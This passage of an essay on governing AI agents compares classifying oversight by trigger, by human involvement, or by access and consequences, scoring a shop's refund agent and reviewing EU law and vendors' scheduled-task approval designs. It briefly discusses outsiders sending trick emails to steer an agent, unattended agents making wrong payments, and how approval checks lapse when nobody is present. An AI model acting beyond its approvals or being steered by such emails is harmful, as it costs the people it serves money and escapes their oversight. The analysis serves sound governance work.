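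The levels have a different weakness because they describe what a design permits, not what people do. If the employee's agent stops to ask her whenever it is unsure about a refund, she is at least an approver by design, but its questions go unanswered while she is at lunch. Feng and colleagues propose measuring an agent's level by giving it benchmark tasks, at first with no help. If it fails, a standby user offers approvals, then feedback, then closer involvement, until it succeeds. This could show how much help an agent needs, but the standby user is always available, and the shop can't count on that. Even a user at her desk may approve requests without reading them, a problem Feng and colleagues leave open.

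It is also unclear where on the scale an organisation should draw its line. Zheng and colleagues come closest to choosing a place. Their levels run from "hands on" through "instructions on", "eyes on" and "mind on" to "mind off", and they expect most real applications to stay in the lowest three. The top two, where people no longer supervise the individual steps, need much stronger justification. That boundary roughly matches the one between approver and observer in Feng and colleagues' scale. But Feng and colleagues argue that agents on either side of it can carry similar risks. Their hypothetical example compares a level 5 agent that can earn money by itself with a level 4 agent that needs only a simple approval to do so.

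The level of human involvement can also change over time. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends relaxing approval requirements as an agent proves reliable. The shop might require a person to approve every refund in January, only those above 50 dollars by April, and none by the summer. The same emails would start the same agent throughout, so an administrator who checked only the list of triggers would see no change.

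## The view that access and consequences draw the line

Suppose that by summer the shop no longer requires anyone to approve a refund. Emails start the agent's runs, and nobody watches them. How much the lack of approval matters depends on what the agent can do without it. If the agent can only draft refunds, mistakes overnight produce forty useless drafts, and someone spends an hour deleting them. If it can pay them, mistakes overnight can produce forty payments to people who weren't owed anything.

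A third view therefore bases oversight on what an agent can read and change, whether anyone can undo the changes, and what decisions it makes about people. The trigger is only one factor among several. Official rules mostly fit this view better than the other two, although lawmakers have paid more attention to agents' decisions than to their access.

### Twelve scores and three tiers

The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)*, which Hannah Liu, Rhea Saxena and Shiv Asthana published in July 2026, is a scoring procedure for organisations that build their own agents. Each agent gets a score from 1 to 3 on each of twelve dimensions, and the scores place it in one of three tiers.

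Several dimensions measure access. For "action authority", an agent scores 1 if it can only read or advise, 2 if it can create or modify content, and 3 if it can carry out full transactions. "System reach" runs from a single internal system to systems that belong to third parties. Two other scores cover how sensitive the data is and the routes by which data could leave the organisation.

Other dimensions, such as "reversibility", measure consequences. "Blast radius" is the scale of the possible harm, from a single user to the whole enterprise or the public. "Temporal coupling" measures whether one mistake can lead to more, with isolated actions scoring 1 and continuous feedback loops scoring 3. The remaining dimensions cover the agent's memory, its influence on the organisation, its control over other agents, and the harm it could do by piecing information together over time.

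Human supervision is also one of the twelve dimensions, called "autonomy". An agent scores 1 if a person must be involved in every action, 2 if it acts while a person can intervene, and 3 if it works with no real-time oversight. None of the dimensions records what starts a run.

The highest single score then determines the tier. An agent with all 1s is in Tier 1, an agent with at least one 2 but no 3s is in Tier 2, and an agent with any 3s is in Tier 3. The published rules also set an average score of 1.5 as a threshold for Tier 2, but this can't change the result, because an agent with that average must have at least one score of 2 or more and is therefore already above Tier 1. The five levels of autonomy can also change the tier. An agent whose user is only an observer goes straight to Tier 3, while levels 3 and 4 can move a borderline agent from Tier 1 to Tier 2.

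Liu and colleagues chose this method so that a low average can't hide a serious risk. One of their examples is a system that advises people who make clinical or financial decisions. It changes nothing itself, and its average is only 1.42, but the method puts it in Tier 3 because it reads regulated data. Someone who judges risk mainly by write actions would miss that risk.

Tier 1 calls for documentation, basic human supervision and audit logs. Tier 2 adds limits on the model's behaviour, a kill switch and closer monitoring. For Tier 3, the suggested controls include third-party validation, continuous monitoring and reports to regulators, and the agent may also need board approval. The Tier 3 controls require a lot of work for each agent, so it matters how many agents are placed in that tier.

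Of the seven illustrative profiles in the framework, four are in Tier 3, the top tier, three are in Tier 2 and none is in Tier 1. Even a code-completion tool that can only suggest text reaches Tier 2, because it remembers the session and sees confidential code, although elsewhere the same paper gives its expected tier as Tier 1. If most of an organisation's agents are in the top tier, the tier doesn't help it decide which of them to look at first.

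### The refund skill, scored twice

The framework has no refund agent among its examples, but its rubric is specific enough to try on one. Suppose the shop's agent can send replies and issue refunds without asking. At noon, the employee calls the skill on a single complaint and watches the run. At three in the morning, an email starts the same skill and nobody is there. One plausible set of scores is this:

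| Dimension | Called at noon | Started by an email at 3 a.m. |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 2: she can step in | 3: nobody is watching |
| Decision scope | 1 | 1 |
| Temporal coupling | 1 | 2: a reply can prompt another email, and so another run |
| Action authority | 3: it can pay | 3 |
| System reach | 3: another company runs the payment service | 3 |
| Blast radius | 1: one customer, whom she chose | 3: anyone who has the address |
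| Persistence of memory | 2 | 2 |
| Reversibility | 2 | 2 |
| Control over other agents | 1 | 1 |
| Data sensitivity | 2 | 2 |
| Aggregation risk | 1 | 1 |
| Data egress paths | 3: emails go outside the shop | 3 |
| **Total** | **22** | **26** |
| **Tier** | **3** | **3** |

The email adds four points across three dimensions, but the tier doesn't change because the agent was already in Tier 3 at noon, when it could pay people. Some of the scores are debatable. For instance, the 3 a.m. run could score a 1 for blast radius, since each run deals with one customer, but the tier would stay the same.

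The framework's profile of a payment agent, which covers company agents for purchasing, payments and claims, leads to a different answer, however. It gives these agents a 1 for action authority, which the rubric defines as "read-only or advisory". No dimension scores a 3, and the agent is in Tier 2. If the shop copied those scores, the noon run would also be in Tier 2, and the email at 3 a.m. would move the agent up to Tier 3 because no one would be supervising it. It's hard to see how an agent that pays people could be read-only, so the rubric seems a better guide than the profile.

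Even on the profile's scores, whether the agent moves up depends more on whether someone oversees the run than on what triggers it. If the email starts a run but the payment waits for an employee's approval, the autonomy score drops back and the agent stays in Tier 2. If the employee starts the run herself and then goes to lunch, the agent scores a 3 for autonomy because nobody is watching it.

If the shop removes the agent's access to the payment service and its permission to send email, the agent can still read the inbox and the order records and leave drafts in a folder. When called at noon, it probably scores no more than 2 on anything, so it falls to Tier 2. The access view is working as intended here, because the shop has lowered the risk by removing a connector, without adding supervision.

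The overnight version of the drafting agent is harder to place because the rubric leaves two readings open. Nobody oversees the agent in real time, so a literal reading gives it a 3 for autonomy and puts it in Tier 3, perhaps with a board vote. A more sensible scorer would give it a 1 or a 2, because no draft has any effect until an employee sends it.

The framework therefore considers supervision as well as access, and lack of supervision alone can put an agent in the top tier, even if the agent has little access. The General Services Administration gives supervision very little weight in its scoring. Its unattended Covid-19 program got the lowest rating, but would be in Tier 3 under ARC. The lower rating looks more reasonable, and it fits with Anthropic's finding that some highly autonomous monitoring work scored low on risk. Liu and colleagues anticipate the objection that their rule is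 too strict. They reply that no number of low-risk properties should offset one high-risk property, and that finding the risk early lets developers build protections around it. This is a good argument for agents that handle regulated data or irreversible payments, but a much weaker one for an agent whose only high score is for running unsupervised.

### The EU AI Act goes by purpose

The twelve dimensions also leave out how much a decision matters to the person it concerns. Blast radius measures the scale of the harm, and decision scope measures influence on the organisation. An agent that ranks job applicants might read one folder and write one list, but somebody may lose the chance of a job because of it.

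The European Union's AI Act sorts systems largely by this kind of consequence. It defines an AI system partly as a machine-based system "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy", but autonomy in that definition only helps decide whether the Act applies. An assistant that follows skills when an employee asks and an agent that emails start can both meet the definition. According to the European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, agents are not a separate category, and the ordinary rules for AI systems and general-purpose models cover them. Autonomy and tool use can matter more for the underlying model, because they may help regulators decide that it poses a systemic risk. This concerns the company that supplies the model, so a furniture shop that uses the model can ignore it.

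The strictest rules for ordinary organisations apply to "high-risk" systems. A system can qualify because it is a safety component of certain regulated products, or is such a product itself. It can also qualify through its use, if the Act lists that use under one of eight areas, which include employment, education, law enforcement and access to essential services. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published for consultation in May, call the intended purpose "the only relevant determinant" for systems that qualify through their use. Human involvement "has no effect" on the classification, since a person's approval doesn't change what the system is for.

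The draft makes one exception, which lets a provider (the company that develops the system or has it developed) exempt a listed system that poses no significant risk, for example because it does only a narrow procedural task or preparatory work. The way people work with the system can help to prove that the risk is low. But a provider can't make a system low-risk just by requiring someone to approve its output, and a system that profiles people can never be exempted.

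On this test, the refund agent is probably not high-risk, whether an employee or an email starts it, because none of the listed uses covers furniture refunds. If the shop wrote a second skill for choosing among job applicants, that use would be high-risk because recruitment is on the list. This would be true whether a manager called the skill on each application or each emailed application started a run. ARC might well rank the refund agent as the riskier of the two, since it can move money and the recruitment agent only reads.

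The recruitment skill could also change the shop's legal position. The European Commission explains in the general part of the draft that a company can take on a provider's obligations if it changes an existing system's purpose in a way that makes the system high-risk. Writing a skill that tells a general office agent to select job applicants looks very much like changing its purpose. Checking the list of triggers wouldn't reveal this, and neither would checking the list of connectors if the agent could already read the mailbox.

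The draft treats several components as one system when they together influence a decision about a person, including agents that coordinate through linked actions. So the shop couldn't have one agent summarise applications, a second score them and a third write the shortlist, and then describe each as a harmless clerical tool. ARC similarly assigns a group of agents the highest tier of any agent in it.

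The draft isn't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the point about purpose follows closely from how the Act itself lists uses.

### Oversight duties and their dates

According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, providers must design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. The oversight has to be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use". The people responsible must be able to understand the system's limits, remain aware of the tendency to trust its output too readily, override or reverse that output, and stop the system safely.

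Article 14 doesn't mention what starts a run, though the trigger could reasonably count as part of the context of use. A stop button does little if an agent runs at night, when everyone allowed to press it is asleep. The provider of a recruitment agent that runs on incoming email would therefore need another way to make oversight effective, such as holding each rejection until a manager has looked at it.

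The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out duties for organisations that use high-risk systems. They must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Employers must also tell the affected workers and their representatives before using such a system at work. These duties, too, are the same for scheduled and called runs. Assigning a named person may be more useful for scheduled runs, where everybody can easily assume that somebody else is checking.

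Neither article applies yet. The high-risk rules were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed them. They now start on 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, such as recruitment, and on 2 August 2028 for systems in regulated products.

Some transparency rules that have applied since August 2026 may affect the refund agent after all, because they cover agents intended to interact with people or generate content. At 3 a.m. the agent writes to the customer directly, whereas at noon the employee could rewrite the draft and send it under her own name. An agent started by incoming emails is more likely to communicate with the public on its own, although the trigger isn't the legal test here either.

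### Decisions with no human review

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, comes closest to making human involvement the dividing line. It gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based "solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right doesn't apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. In the contract and consent cases, the person can still demand human intervention and contest the decision.

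The decision must therefore be both important enough and made without real human involvement. Refusing a refund on a 90-dollar lamp probably isn't important enough, although a customer who is legally owed the money might argue that the refusal has a legal effect. Automatically rejecting a job application much more clearly qualifies.

Whether a person or an event starts the run makes no difference to whether the decisions are solely automated. If a manager calls the recruitment skill on forty applications and the agent sends the rejections without her review, the decisions are solely automated. If an email starts the run overnight and she decides each case in the morning, they aren't, provided that she actually considers each one. European data protection authorities say in their guidance that a token review doesn't count, and that the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change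 the decision.

Having a person at the end of the process may not be enough. In 2023 the Court of Justice ruled on Schufa, a German credit agency that supplied automated credit scores to lenders. The court held that producing a score was itself an automated decision if the lender drew strongly on it, even though the lender made the final decision. A shop whose managers nearly always accept the agent's ranking should probably worry about this ruling.

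A human reviewer doesn't stop a recruitment system from being high-risk under the AI Act, but a reviewer who really decides can take the decision outside Article 22 of the GDPR. An organisation that adds an approval step to its recruitment agent may therefore address Article 22 without changing the agent's classification under the AI Act.

### Singapore and NIST

Guidance specific to agents is newer and mostly voluntary. Singapore launched its Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI in January 2026, and Digital Policy Alert's *Updated Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* records a revision in May. The law firm Baker McKenzie (2026) lists the framework's four parts: assess and limit the risks in advance, make humans meaningfully accountable, put technical controls in place, and enable end users to act responsibly.

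What starts a run isn't one of the four. An organisation could consider it when assessing risks, but only as one factor among others in the job it is giving the agent. Compliance is voluntary, though Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* points out that organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do. That includes agents they buy as well as agents they build, so a shop would be accountable for a bad refund even if a software company had supplied the agent.

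In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is working on access more directly. Its *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) sets out plans for voluntary guidelines, shared protocols and research into how an agent proves its identity. According to the law firm Pillsbury, a proposed NIST project would look at how to authenticate agents, define their permissions and control what they are authorised to do inside a company. None of this work is binding. Questions about an agent's identity and permissions arise just as much when an employee started the run as when a schedule or event did.

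None of these rules or plans classifies systems by what starts them. The AI Act classifies them by use, Article 22 considers both the effect of a decision and the absence of human review, and NIST's project concentrates on identity and permissions. Lawmakers could have written separate rules for systems that start on their own, just as software vendors price attended and unattended robots separately, but so far they mostly haven't.

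### Keeping the list of access up to date

The most serious problem with the access view is that it is hard to apply. An administrator can see at once that an agent has an event trigger, but finding out everything the agent can read and change takes much longer, and the answer may be out of date within a month.

The refund agent has only three connectors, but even these may expose sensitive data. The mailbox may contain salary discussions and password-reset links for other services. The order records may include addresses and notes that reveal something about a customer's health, such as a request for delivery to a ground-floor bedroom. If a colleague then adds a connector to the accounting software so that the agent can look up invoices, the old score no longer describes the agent. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their framework gives a static snapshot and that different people may score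 the same agent differently. They recommend scoring it again whenever its capabilities, tools or setting change, which could mean every week for a busy team. Their own payment profile doesn't match their rubric, which suggests that inconsistent scoring is a significant problem.

*AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) argues that a provider's basic job under EU law is to make an "exhaustive inventory" of an agent's external actions, data flows, connected systems and affected persons. It also concludes that high-risk agents whose behaviour drifts untraceably can't currently meet the AI Act's essential requirements. If that is right, a complete list of permissions wouldn't be enough, because the agent may come to use the same permissions differently.

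A defender of the access view can partly answer this, because much of the list also consists of settings. An administrator can look up which connectors an agent has and whether they allow writing, and can block either. The list of triggers can have gaps too, as it does for Microsoft's agents. It's still difficult to work out what each permission leads to, such as everything somebody could do with the contents of a mailbox. There's no quick way to do this, so the trigger is a reasonable place to begin for an organisation with hundreds of agents.

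An event trigger also deserves a place in the final score because it adds exposure and volume, which an access list leaves out. Exposure means that outsiders can decide when the agent runs and what it reads. The employee at noon might also call the skill on a dishonest customer's email, but she has seen the email first and can choose not to. Volume means that the agent may run far more often than any employee would call the skill.

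Some invented numbers show how these combine with access. Suppose the agent wrongly pays one refund in a hundred, at 90 dollars each. If employees call it on ten complaints a day, the expected loss is 9 dollars a day, before subtracting any mistakes they catch. If sixty emails a day start it instead, the loss is 54 dollars. If people learn about the agent and send trick emails that raise the error rate to three in a hundred, the loss is 162 dollars, eighteen times the loss when employees call the same skill. If the shop removes the agent's ability to pay, though, the direct loss is zero in all three cases.

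ARC doesn't represent this very well. Exposure and volume can raise the scores for blast radius and temporal coupling, as they did for the 3 a.m. run, but no dimension counts the number of runs. Because only the highest score matters, the trigger can't change the rating of an agent that is already in Tier 3. A scorer could add a thirteenth dimension for who can start a run and how often, and use the total score to rank agents within a tier. With the scores above, the shop would look at the 3 a.m. agent before the noon one, while still treating both as agents that can pay out money.

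## How scheduled agent products combine both kinds of use

Several companies now sell products that let an employee save a task once and then start it by hand, schedule it or, in many of them, have incoming messages start it. The instructions, model and connectors are the same in each case. If a vendor still applies different rules depending on how the task starts, it must think the trigger matters, and the details of those rules may show why.

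### One task with several triggers

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, offers one of the widest choices. Each of its cloud scheduled tasks (formerly called routines) consists of a saved prompt, one or more code repositories and a set of connectors. The tasks normally run on Anthropic's computers, so they continue after the owner closes her laptop.

A task can start on a schedule, when another program calls it, when something happens on GitHub, or through any combination of these. In Anthropic's example, a task that reviews pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code) can run every night, whenever a deployment script calls it, and whenever a new pull request arrives. The owner can also start it by clicking "Run now". Because one task can produce called, scheduled and event-triggered runs on the same day, it makes little sense to class the task itself as a skill or an agent.

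In these products, "scheduled" doesn't always mean that a task runs at a set time. A "scheduled task" in Claude Code can have only a GitHub trigger, in which case it runs when something happens on GitHub. Google uses the word just as broadly for Gemini Spark, an agent that for now works only with personal accounts. Google's *Create & manage schedules for tasks in Gemini Spark* uses "schedule" for any automatic trigger, and one of its examples is proposing a new itinerary when the user's flight is delayed. Someone who sees "scheduled" on a settings page therefore can't tell whether the task starts at a set time or in response to an event, such as an email from a stranger.

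A new Claude Code task includes every connector its owner has already set up, unless she removes some. Claude can use those connectors during a run, including for write actions. Suppose the furniture shop's web developer has connected her email and the company's order records, and then creates a task that checks the website's code each night. If she accepts the defaults, the task will have access to her email and the order records even though it needs neither. Anthropic tells owners to remove any connectors a task doesn't need. That advice matters more for a scheduled task than for an ordinary chat, because she makes the choice once and the task may run for months.

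### Scheduling a task instead of a skill

In TechWolf's course, employees learn that they schedule a task, not a skill. The task is one use of the skill with a prompt around it, and it runs in Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work.

TechWolf suggests two questions for deciding whether to schedule work or call the skill by hand: does the work happen on a known rhythm, and does the employee want to wait for it to finish? Neither question is about risk, so a batch of refunds suits a schedule by both tests, just as a news summary does.

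The rest of the course is more cautious. It advises staff to run a task by hand once before scheduling it, and to give the first scheduled task a week before adding another. Tasks should also run when staff will be there, such as at 9:15 for someone who is always in the office at nine. TechWolf wants the result to arrive when the employee would otherwise have started the work herself. A scheduled run is quite similar to a called run if its owner reads the result ten minutes later.

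TechWolf also tells staff to keep their laptops awake so that the morning tasks can run. That advice is already out of date for many users because, according to Anthropic's *Schedule recurring tasks in Claude Cowork*, these tasks now run in the cloud unless the owner ties one to a folder on her computer. Previously, closing the laptop stopped the work, so a task rarely ran for long without its owner nearby.

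Google separates the same parts as TechWolf. In Gemini Spark, the task is what the user wants done, the schedule is when to do it, and the skill is how. OpenAI instead defines an agent as a trigger, a process and tools, which makes the "when" part of the agent.

In OpenAI's worked examples, whether an agent needs approval depends on the action it is about to take, not on what started it. One agent summarises marketing campaigns every Monday at ten and needs approval before any budget changes. Another sorts product feedback when someone submits a form in Slack, a workplace chat service, and needs approval before it submits a ticket.

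Runs started from Slack are also hard to classify, because a person's message can start an agent without being a request to it. The builder of a workspace agent, OpenAI's product for teams, can connect it to a Slack channel and choose whether it responds only when someone mentions it by name or to every message in the channel. With the first setting, an employee calls the agent. With the second, an employee who tells a colleague that another table has arrived scratched may start a run without meaning to.

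Some teams want an agent that starts without being called. OpenAI's *Introducing workspace agents in ChatGPT* (2026) describes one that the company's product team uses to answer employees' questions in Slack. The agent links to the relevant documents and can file a ticket when it finds a new issue. It would be less useful if people had to remember to call it.

### From no approval prompts to an automated check

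Anthropic changed how Claude Code's cloud tasks handle approval during 2026. In the middle of the year, it told owners that runs had no approval prompts, so Claude could use every tool in an included connector, even those that write. The owner's protection came from which services she had connected, which websites the run could reach and which branches of the code it could change. (A branch is a separate copy of the code that people can review before merging it into the main version.) This was close to a pure form of the access view, because the owner limited what the task could touch and then nobody supervised it unless she happened to open the run.

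By November this had changed. A new run in Anthropic's cloud now normally begins in "auto mode", in which a second model allows or blocks actions that would otherwise need the owner's approval. Something other than the working agent therefore checks these actions first, although it may not reliably catch harmful ones.

Actions that match a rule requiring Claude to ask still wait for a person. A single blocked action doesn't end the run, but once blocks reach a set threshold, an approval prompt appears and the run waits until someone opens it and answers. If auto mode is unavailable, for example because the organisation has turned it off, the run keeps the permission mode it launched in.

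This change did not affect the triggers or the default of including every connector. But on the five-level scale of Feng and colleagues, the owner's role moved from close to an observer towards an occasional approver.

One access limit became weaker over the same period. In the mid-2026 version, Claude could push changes only to branches with names starting with "claude/", unless the owner turned this limit off for a repository. In the November version, Claude uses such branches unless the prompt directs it elsewhere, and Anthropic refers owners who want a firm restriction to GitHub's own branch rules. An owner who set up a task in June and hasn't read the new page may not realise that she now has to set up this protection herself. Anthropic does label the feature a research preview and warn that its behaviour may change.

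The November documentation also addresses whether an instruction written months ago counts as permission today, which matters a great deal for the argument from presence. According to Anthropic, Claude carries out the saved prompt because it is the task's assignment, but the prompt isn't live input from the owner and can't serve as consent for actions during the run. Suppose the shop's manager writes a prompt in March telling the agent to deal with all refund requests. In June the agent still has her instruction to follow, but she hasn't agreed to any particular payment. Anthropic's distinction seems right, and it supports the view that a person who is there to start a run contributes something that a stored instruction doesn't.

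### Publishing a page without asking

According to the documentation, what started a run can determine whether Claude has to ask before publishing a new "artifact", which is a web page, such as a report, that it has written. In "Accept edits" mode, as opposed to auto mode, Claude can publish the page without asking if a schedule or "Run now" started the run, but it has to ask first if a call from another program or a GitHub event did.

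Companies that classify tasks by trigger usually separate those a person starts from those that start automatically. Anthropic's guide to loops does roughly the same, grouping events and schedules together as "proactive". Here, though, the line separates tasks that run when their owner chooses, by click or by schedule, from tasks that an outside event starts. A GitHub event can come from whoever opens a pull request, and a call can come from any program or person with the secret token.

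Polling is one reason to group schedules with events. But if the concern is that a stranger can decide when an agent runs, a schedule set for seven o'clock is more like an employee's click than an incoming email.

The match isn't exact. A call from another program may come from the owner's own script, which she set to run at midnight, so she chose the timing. A run that she schedules can still read a dishonest customer's email. Anthropic also doesn't draw the line in the same place everywhere, since it labels text that someone adds through "Run now" as untrusted, just like text that arrives with a program's call.

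The rule also covers very little. A new page is visible only to the owner until she shares it, so the harm from a bad one is small. If the page would have extra capabilities, such as calling connectors, even a scheduled run has to ask first. Anthropic sets seven conditions that must all hold before a scheduled run can update an existing page without asking. For instance, the page must not be public, and the people the owner has shared it with must not automatically see each new version. These conditions concern access and consequences, and the trigger is one more condition alongside them.

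OpenAI draws a similar line for much larger amounts of work. ChatGPT's scheduled tasks can run at set times or respond to activity in Gmail, Slack or GitHub. According to OpenAI's *Scheduled tasks in ChatGPT*, administrators of workspaces for large companies and universities must turn on a separate setting before members can create event-triggered tasks. In workspaces for healthcare organisations, this setting is off by default. OpenAI's agreement with those customers on protecting patient data doesn't cover event-triggered tasks, and OpenAI tells these customers not to use such tasks for patient data.

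Volume may be part of the reason. A recurring task in ChatGPT can run at most once an hour, or 24 times a day. A user's event-triggered tasks can together run up to 30 times an hour and 720 times a day.

However, a separate setting for event-triggered tasks can miss some of an agent's exposure to messages from strangers. In one of OpenAI's illustrations, a user asks ChatGPT to tell her when a package has been delivered, and ChatGPT sets up an hourly check of her Gmail. The check runs on a schedule, so the setting presumably doesn't affect it. The agent still reads whatever strangers have sent her, up to an hour after it arrives.

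### Always-on agents

Anthropic's *Building always-on agents* (2026), a guide for companies that want to add these agents to their products, describes a more ordinary system than the name suggests. "Always-on" agents look like the clearest case of a different kind of system because they seem to work continuously and decide for themselves when to act.

An always-on agent is a long series of runs, each started by a trigger, though the user experiences it as one agent that never stops. When an event arrives, a session starts. The agent works through the same loop as any other agent, saves information about what happened and goes idle until the next event. It is idle most of the time and uses no tokens while it waits.

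The guide lists five parts that surround the loop. An event inbox and timers control when the agent wakes, memory carries information from one run to the next, permissions limit what the agent may do, and an outbox delivers its work to the user.

Without the inbox, event sources would call the agent directly, so two events that arrive together could start competing runs, and a crash could lose an event. At the shop, a customer might send two emails about her scratched table a few seconds apart. Two runs could each check the order records, find no refund and pay her. With an inbox, a small program writes each event to a permanent list, usually a database table, and a background worker picks events from the list. If the worker handles them one at a time, the second run starts after the first has recorded its payment.

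The inbox can also remove duplicates, so an email that the mail system delivers twice needn't start two runs. The customer's two emails are different messages, though, so both would probably stay on the list, and the agent would still have to detect that they concern the same table. ChatGPT sometimes groups several events into one run, which might help here.

Memory blurs the difference between the two ways of using AI more than the inbox does, because a run that a person starts can depend partly on notes from an unattended one. Suppose the shop's refund agent records overnight that a customer has already had a refund. At noon an employee asks it about that customer and watches the whole run. If the note is wrong, the answer may be wrong too, and she may see nothing strange.

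Anthropic says these agents have become more popular because recent models are better at judging when to check in with the user and because long tasks have become much cheaper. On one benchmark of long coding tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 cost 78% less per solved task than Opus 5. Cost is now less of a reason not to leave an agent looking for work all day.

At least one agent does not sleep between triggers. Laude Institute's *Headlong* (2026) presents open-source software, built with MIT, in which the agent keeps generating thoughts between messages on topics it chooses. A message from a person becomes another observation in that stream instead of starting a session. Asking what started a run is not much use when the run has continued for weeks, but it still makes sense to ask who can step in and what the agent can change. Headlong is a prototype, so little depends on it yet, but it shows that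 classifying agents by what starts them works only if they stop between runs.

### When an action needs approval and nobody is there

All of these products need a way to handle approval prompts that appear when nobody is there to answer them.

ChatGPT's scheduled tasks pause until the user reviews the action. Claude Cowork lets the owner choose an approval mode for each task. If she has set a connector's tool to "Always ask", the run may wait for her or may finish without the tool. If it finishes without the tool, the shop's agent might send a customer a reply about a refund that it hasn't made.

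*Schedule tasks*, from the French company Mistral, explains that sensitive connector actions, such as sending an email or modifying a file, normally need confirmation. An owner who wants a task to finish without her can choose "Always allow" for those actions in advance. She then approves a kind of action, such as sending emails, without knowing what the emails will say or who will get them. Mistral recommends unattended runs mainly for prompts that only read, such as summaries and briefings.

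Copilot Cowork, Microsoft's agent for office work, combines both kinds of use in several ways. *Get started with Cowork* explains that Copilot may collect the necessary approvals while the user sets up a recurring task, so that later runs can go unattended. When the user activates a scheduled prompt, Microsoft also offers to run it immediately so that they can watch the first run and approve its actions. This called run is a sensible rehearsal for the unattended ones, although it can only show what the agent does with that day's data.

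Copilot Cowork has a more careful default for tasks that start from emails, Teams messages or meetings. *(Co)work in Progress* (ilyagrebnov, 2026), a post on Microsoft's product blog, explains that these tasks draft their work and wait for approval, and that the user decides how much autonomy each trigger gets. In one example, a customer's email about renewing a contract leads the agent to analyse the account and draft a reply for the user to review. How closely a person supervises a run can therefore depend partly on what triggered it. For example, a user could let the agent act alone on messages from her manager but require approval when a customer writes.

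Google warns in *Use Gemini Spark to manage your tasks and workflows in Gemini Apps* that users may be unable to stop an unintended action if a schedule runs while they are offline. It advises them against scheduling anything they consider sensitive, though some tasks need their confirmation first.

| Product | What can start a run | Where it runs | When an action needs approval |
|---|---|---|---|
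| Anthropic's Claude Code cloud tasks | Schedule, another program, GitHub event, "Run now" | Anthropic's cloud or the customer's own servers | A second model usually decides; some actions wait for a person |
| Anthropic's Claude Cowork | Schedule, or on demand | Cloud, or the owner's computer for tasks tied to a folder | The run waits or finishes without the tool |
| OpenAI's ChatGPT scheduled tasks | Schedule; Gmail, Slack or GitHub event | ChatGPT | The task pauses until the user reviews it |
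| Mistral's scheduled tasks | Schedule | Mistral's workflow system | The owner can allow the action in advance |
| Microsoft's Copilot Cowork | Request; schedule; email, Teams or meeting event | Microsoft's cloud, with browser steps on the user's computer | The user approves at setup or reviews a draft |
| Google's Gemini Spark | Schedule, matching email, news on a topic, "Run now" | Google's cloud | Some tasks need confirmation |

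### Which view fits the products

The products best fit the second view, which looks at how involved a person is during the run. If a task runs at three in the morning instead of noon, an approval prompt may not reach anybody, and the vendors have clearly put a lot of work into that problem. They disagree about the solution, which suggests that nobody has found a very good one.

The access view fits the products differently, because access limits work the same however a run starts. OpenAI's *Trigger a Workspace Agent from the API* (2026), a tutorial on starting an agent from another program, says the call only starts the run. The agent's instructions, app permissions and approval settings control what follows. A builder can also restrict a workspace agent's email tool to recipients at one domain. At the shop, this kind of limit would stop the refund agent from emailing anyone outside that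 domain, whether or not anyone was at her desk.

However, commercial pressure may push access the other way. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* introduces scheduled runs for agents that companies build on its platform, and quotes Sara Du, a customer and start-up founder. Du's users prefer a few agents to many, and scheduling lets them "bundle more capabilities into one autonomous agent". But an agent that does five jobs needs the connectors for all five, and has them on every run.

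In most of these products, the same saved work can be called by a person or start by itself, so the simple trigger view, which separates called skills from self-starting agents, fits badly. A narrower version that focuses on whether outsiders can start the work fits better. Anthropic and OpenAI both treat outside events as a special case, and Microsoft lets the user set autonomy separately for each trigger. For an organisation, asking whether an outsider can start the work is probably more useful than asking whether it starts by itself.

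Vendors made these choices, though, and they have reasons besides safety. A company that sells unattended work wants the work to finish, and every approval prompt can stall it. The shop would face the same trade-off. If it holds every overnight refund for approval, the employee who arrives at nine may find forty prompts, and she probably won't read the fortieth as carefully as the first.

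## Whose authority a run uses when nobody is present

The shop can hold an overnight refund until someone arrives at nine to approve it, but the agent needs a login before it can even open the customer's order. During the day, an employee is there to sign in. Overnight, the agent has to use access that somebody arranged earlier.

How a run starts affects whose login the agent can use. In a called run, the agent can use the caller's login and ask for a new one if it stops working. In Copilot Studio, Microsoft lets administrators forbid agents from using maker credentials, the login of the agent's builder. After that, an agent that an employee calls asks her to sign in, while agents that a schedule or an event starts "fail due to missing credentials".

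### Delegated access and an agent's own identity

With delegated access, a person lets the agent use her permissions, and other systems treat the agent's actions as hers. The agent usually gets a token, a temporary digital pass, instead of her password. An agent with its own identity signs in under its own name and has only the permissions that someone has given it. Microsoft suggests giving agents their own identity for scheduled tasks and monitoring, where there may be no user to act for.

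Delegated access usefully limits an agent to what the employee's own account can do. If her account can't issue refunds above 100 dollars, the agent can't either when it uses her login.

But it works best while she is around. Microsoft says that Copilot Studio agents ask users to sign in again whenever a token expires or the other service revokes it. Suppose the employee calls the skill on forty complaints and goes to lunch, and her token expires after the twentieth. The agent then needs her to sign in while she is away, so a called run can hit the same problem as an overnight one, but partway through.

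In an online discussion in March, a customer asked Microsoft (2026) about a similar case, in which an agent starts from a user's prompt but carries on later without her. The customer wanted to know when the agent stops acting on the user's behalf, mainly because of concerns about licences. Leandro Iwase of Microsoft replied that the distinction depends on "identity, authorization context, and how actions are executed", which leaves out what started the run.

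### Maker credentials in Copilot Studio

As of spring 2026, event triggers in Copilot Studio could use only the credentials of the agent's maker. Microsoft warns that other people who use such an agent may be able to access data, or have the agent act, with the maker's permissions. The maker sees a reminder of this before publishing.

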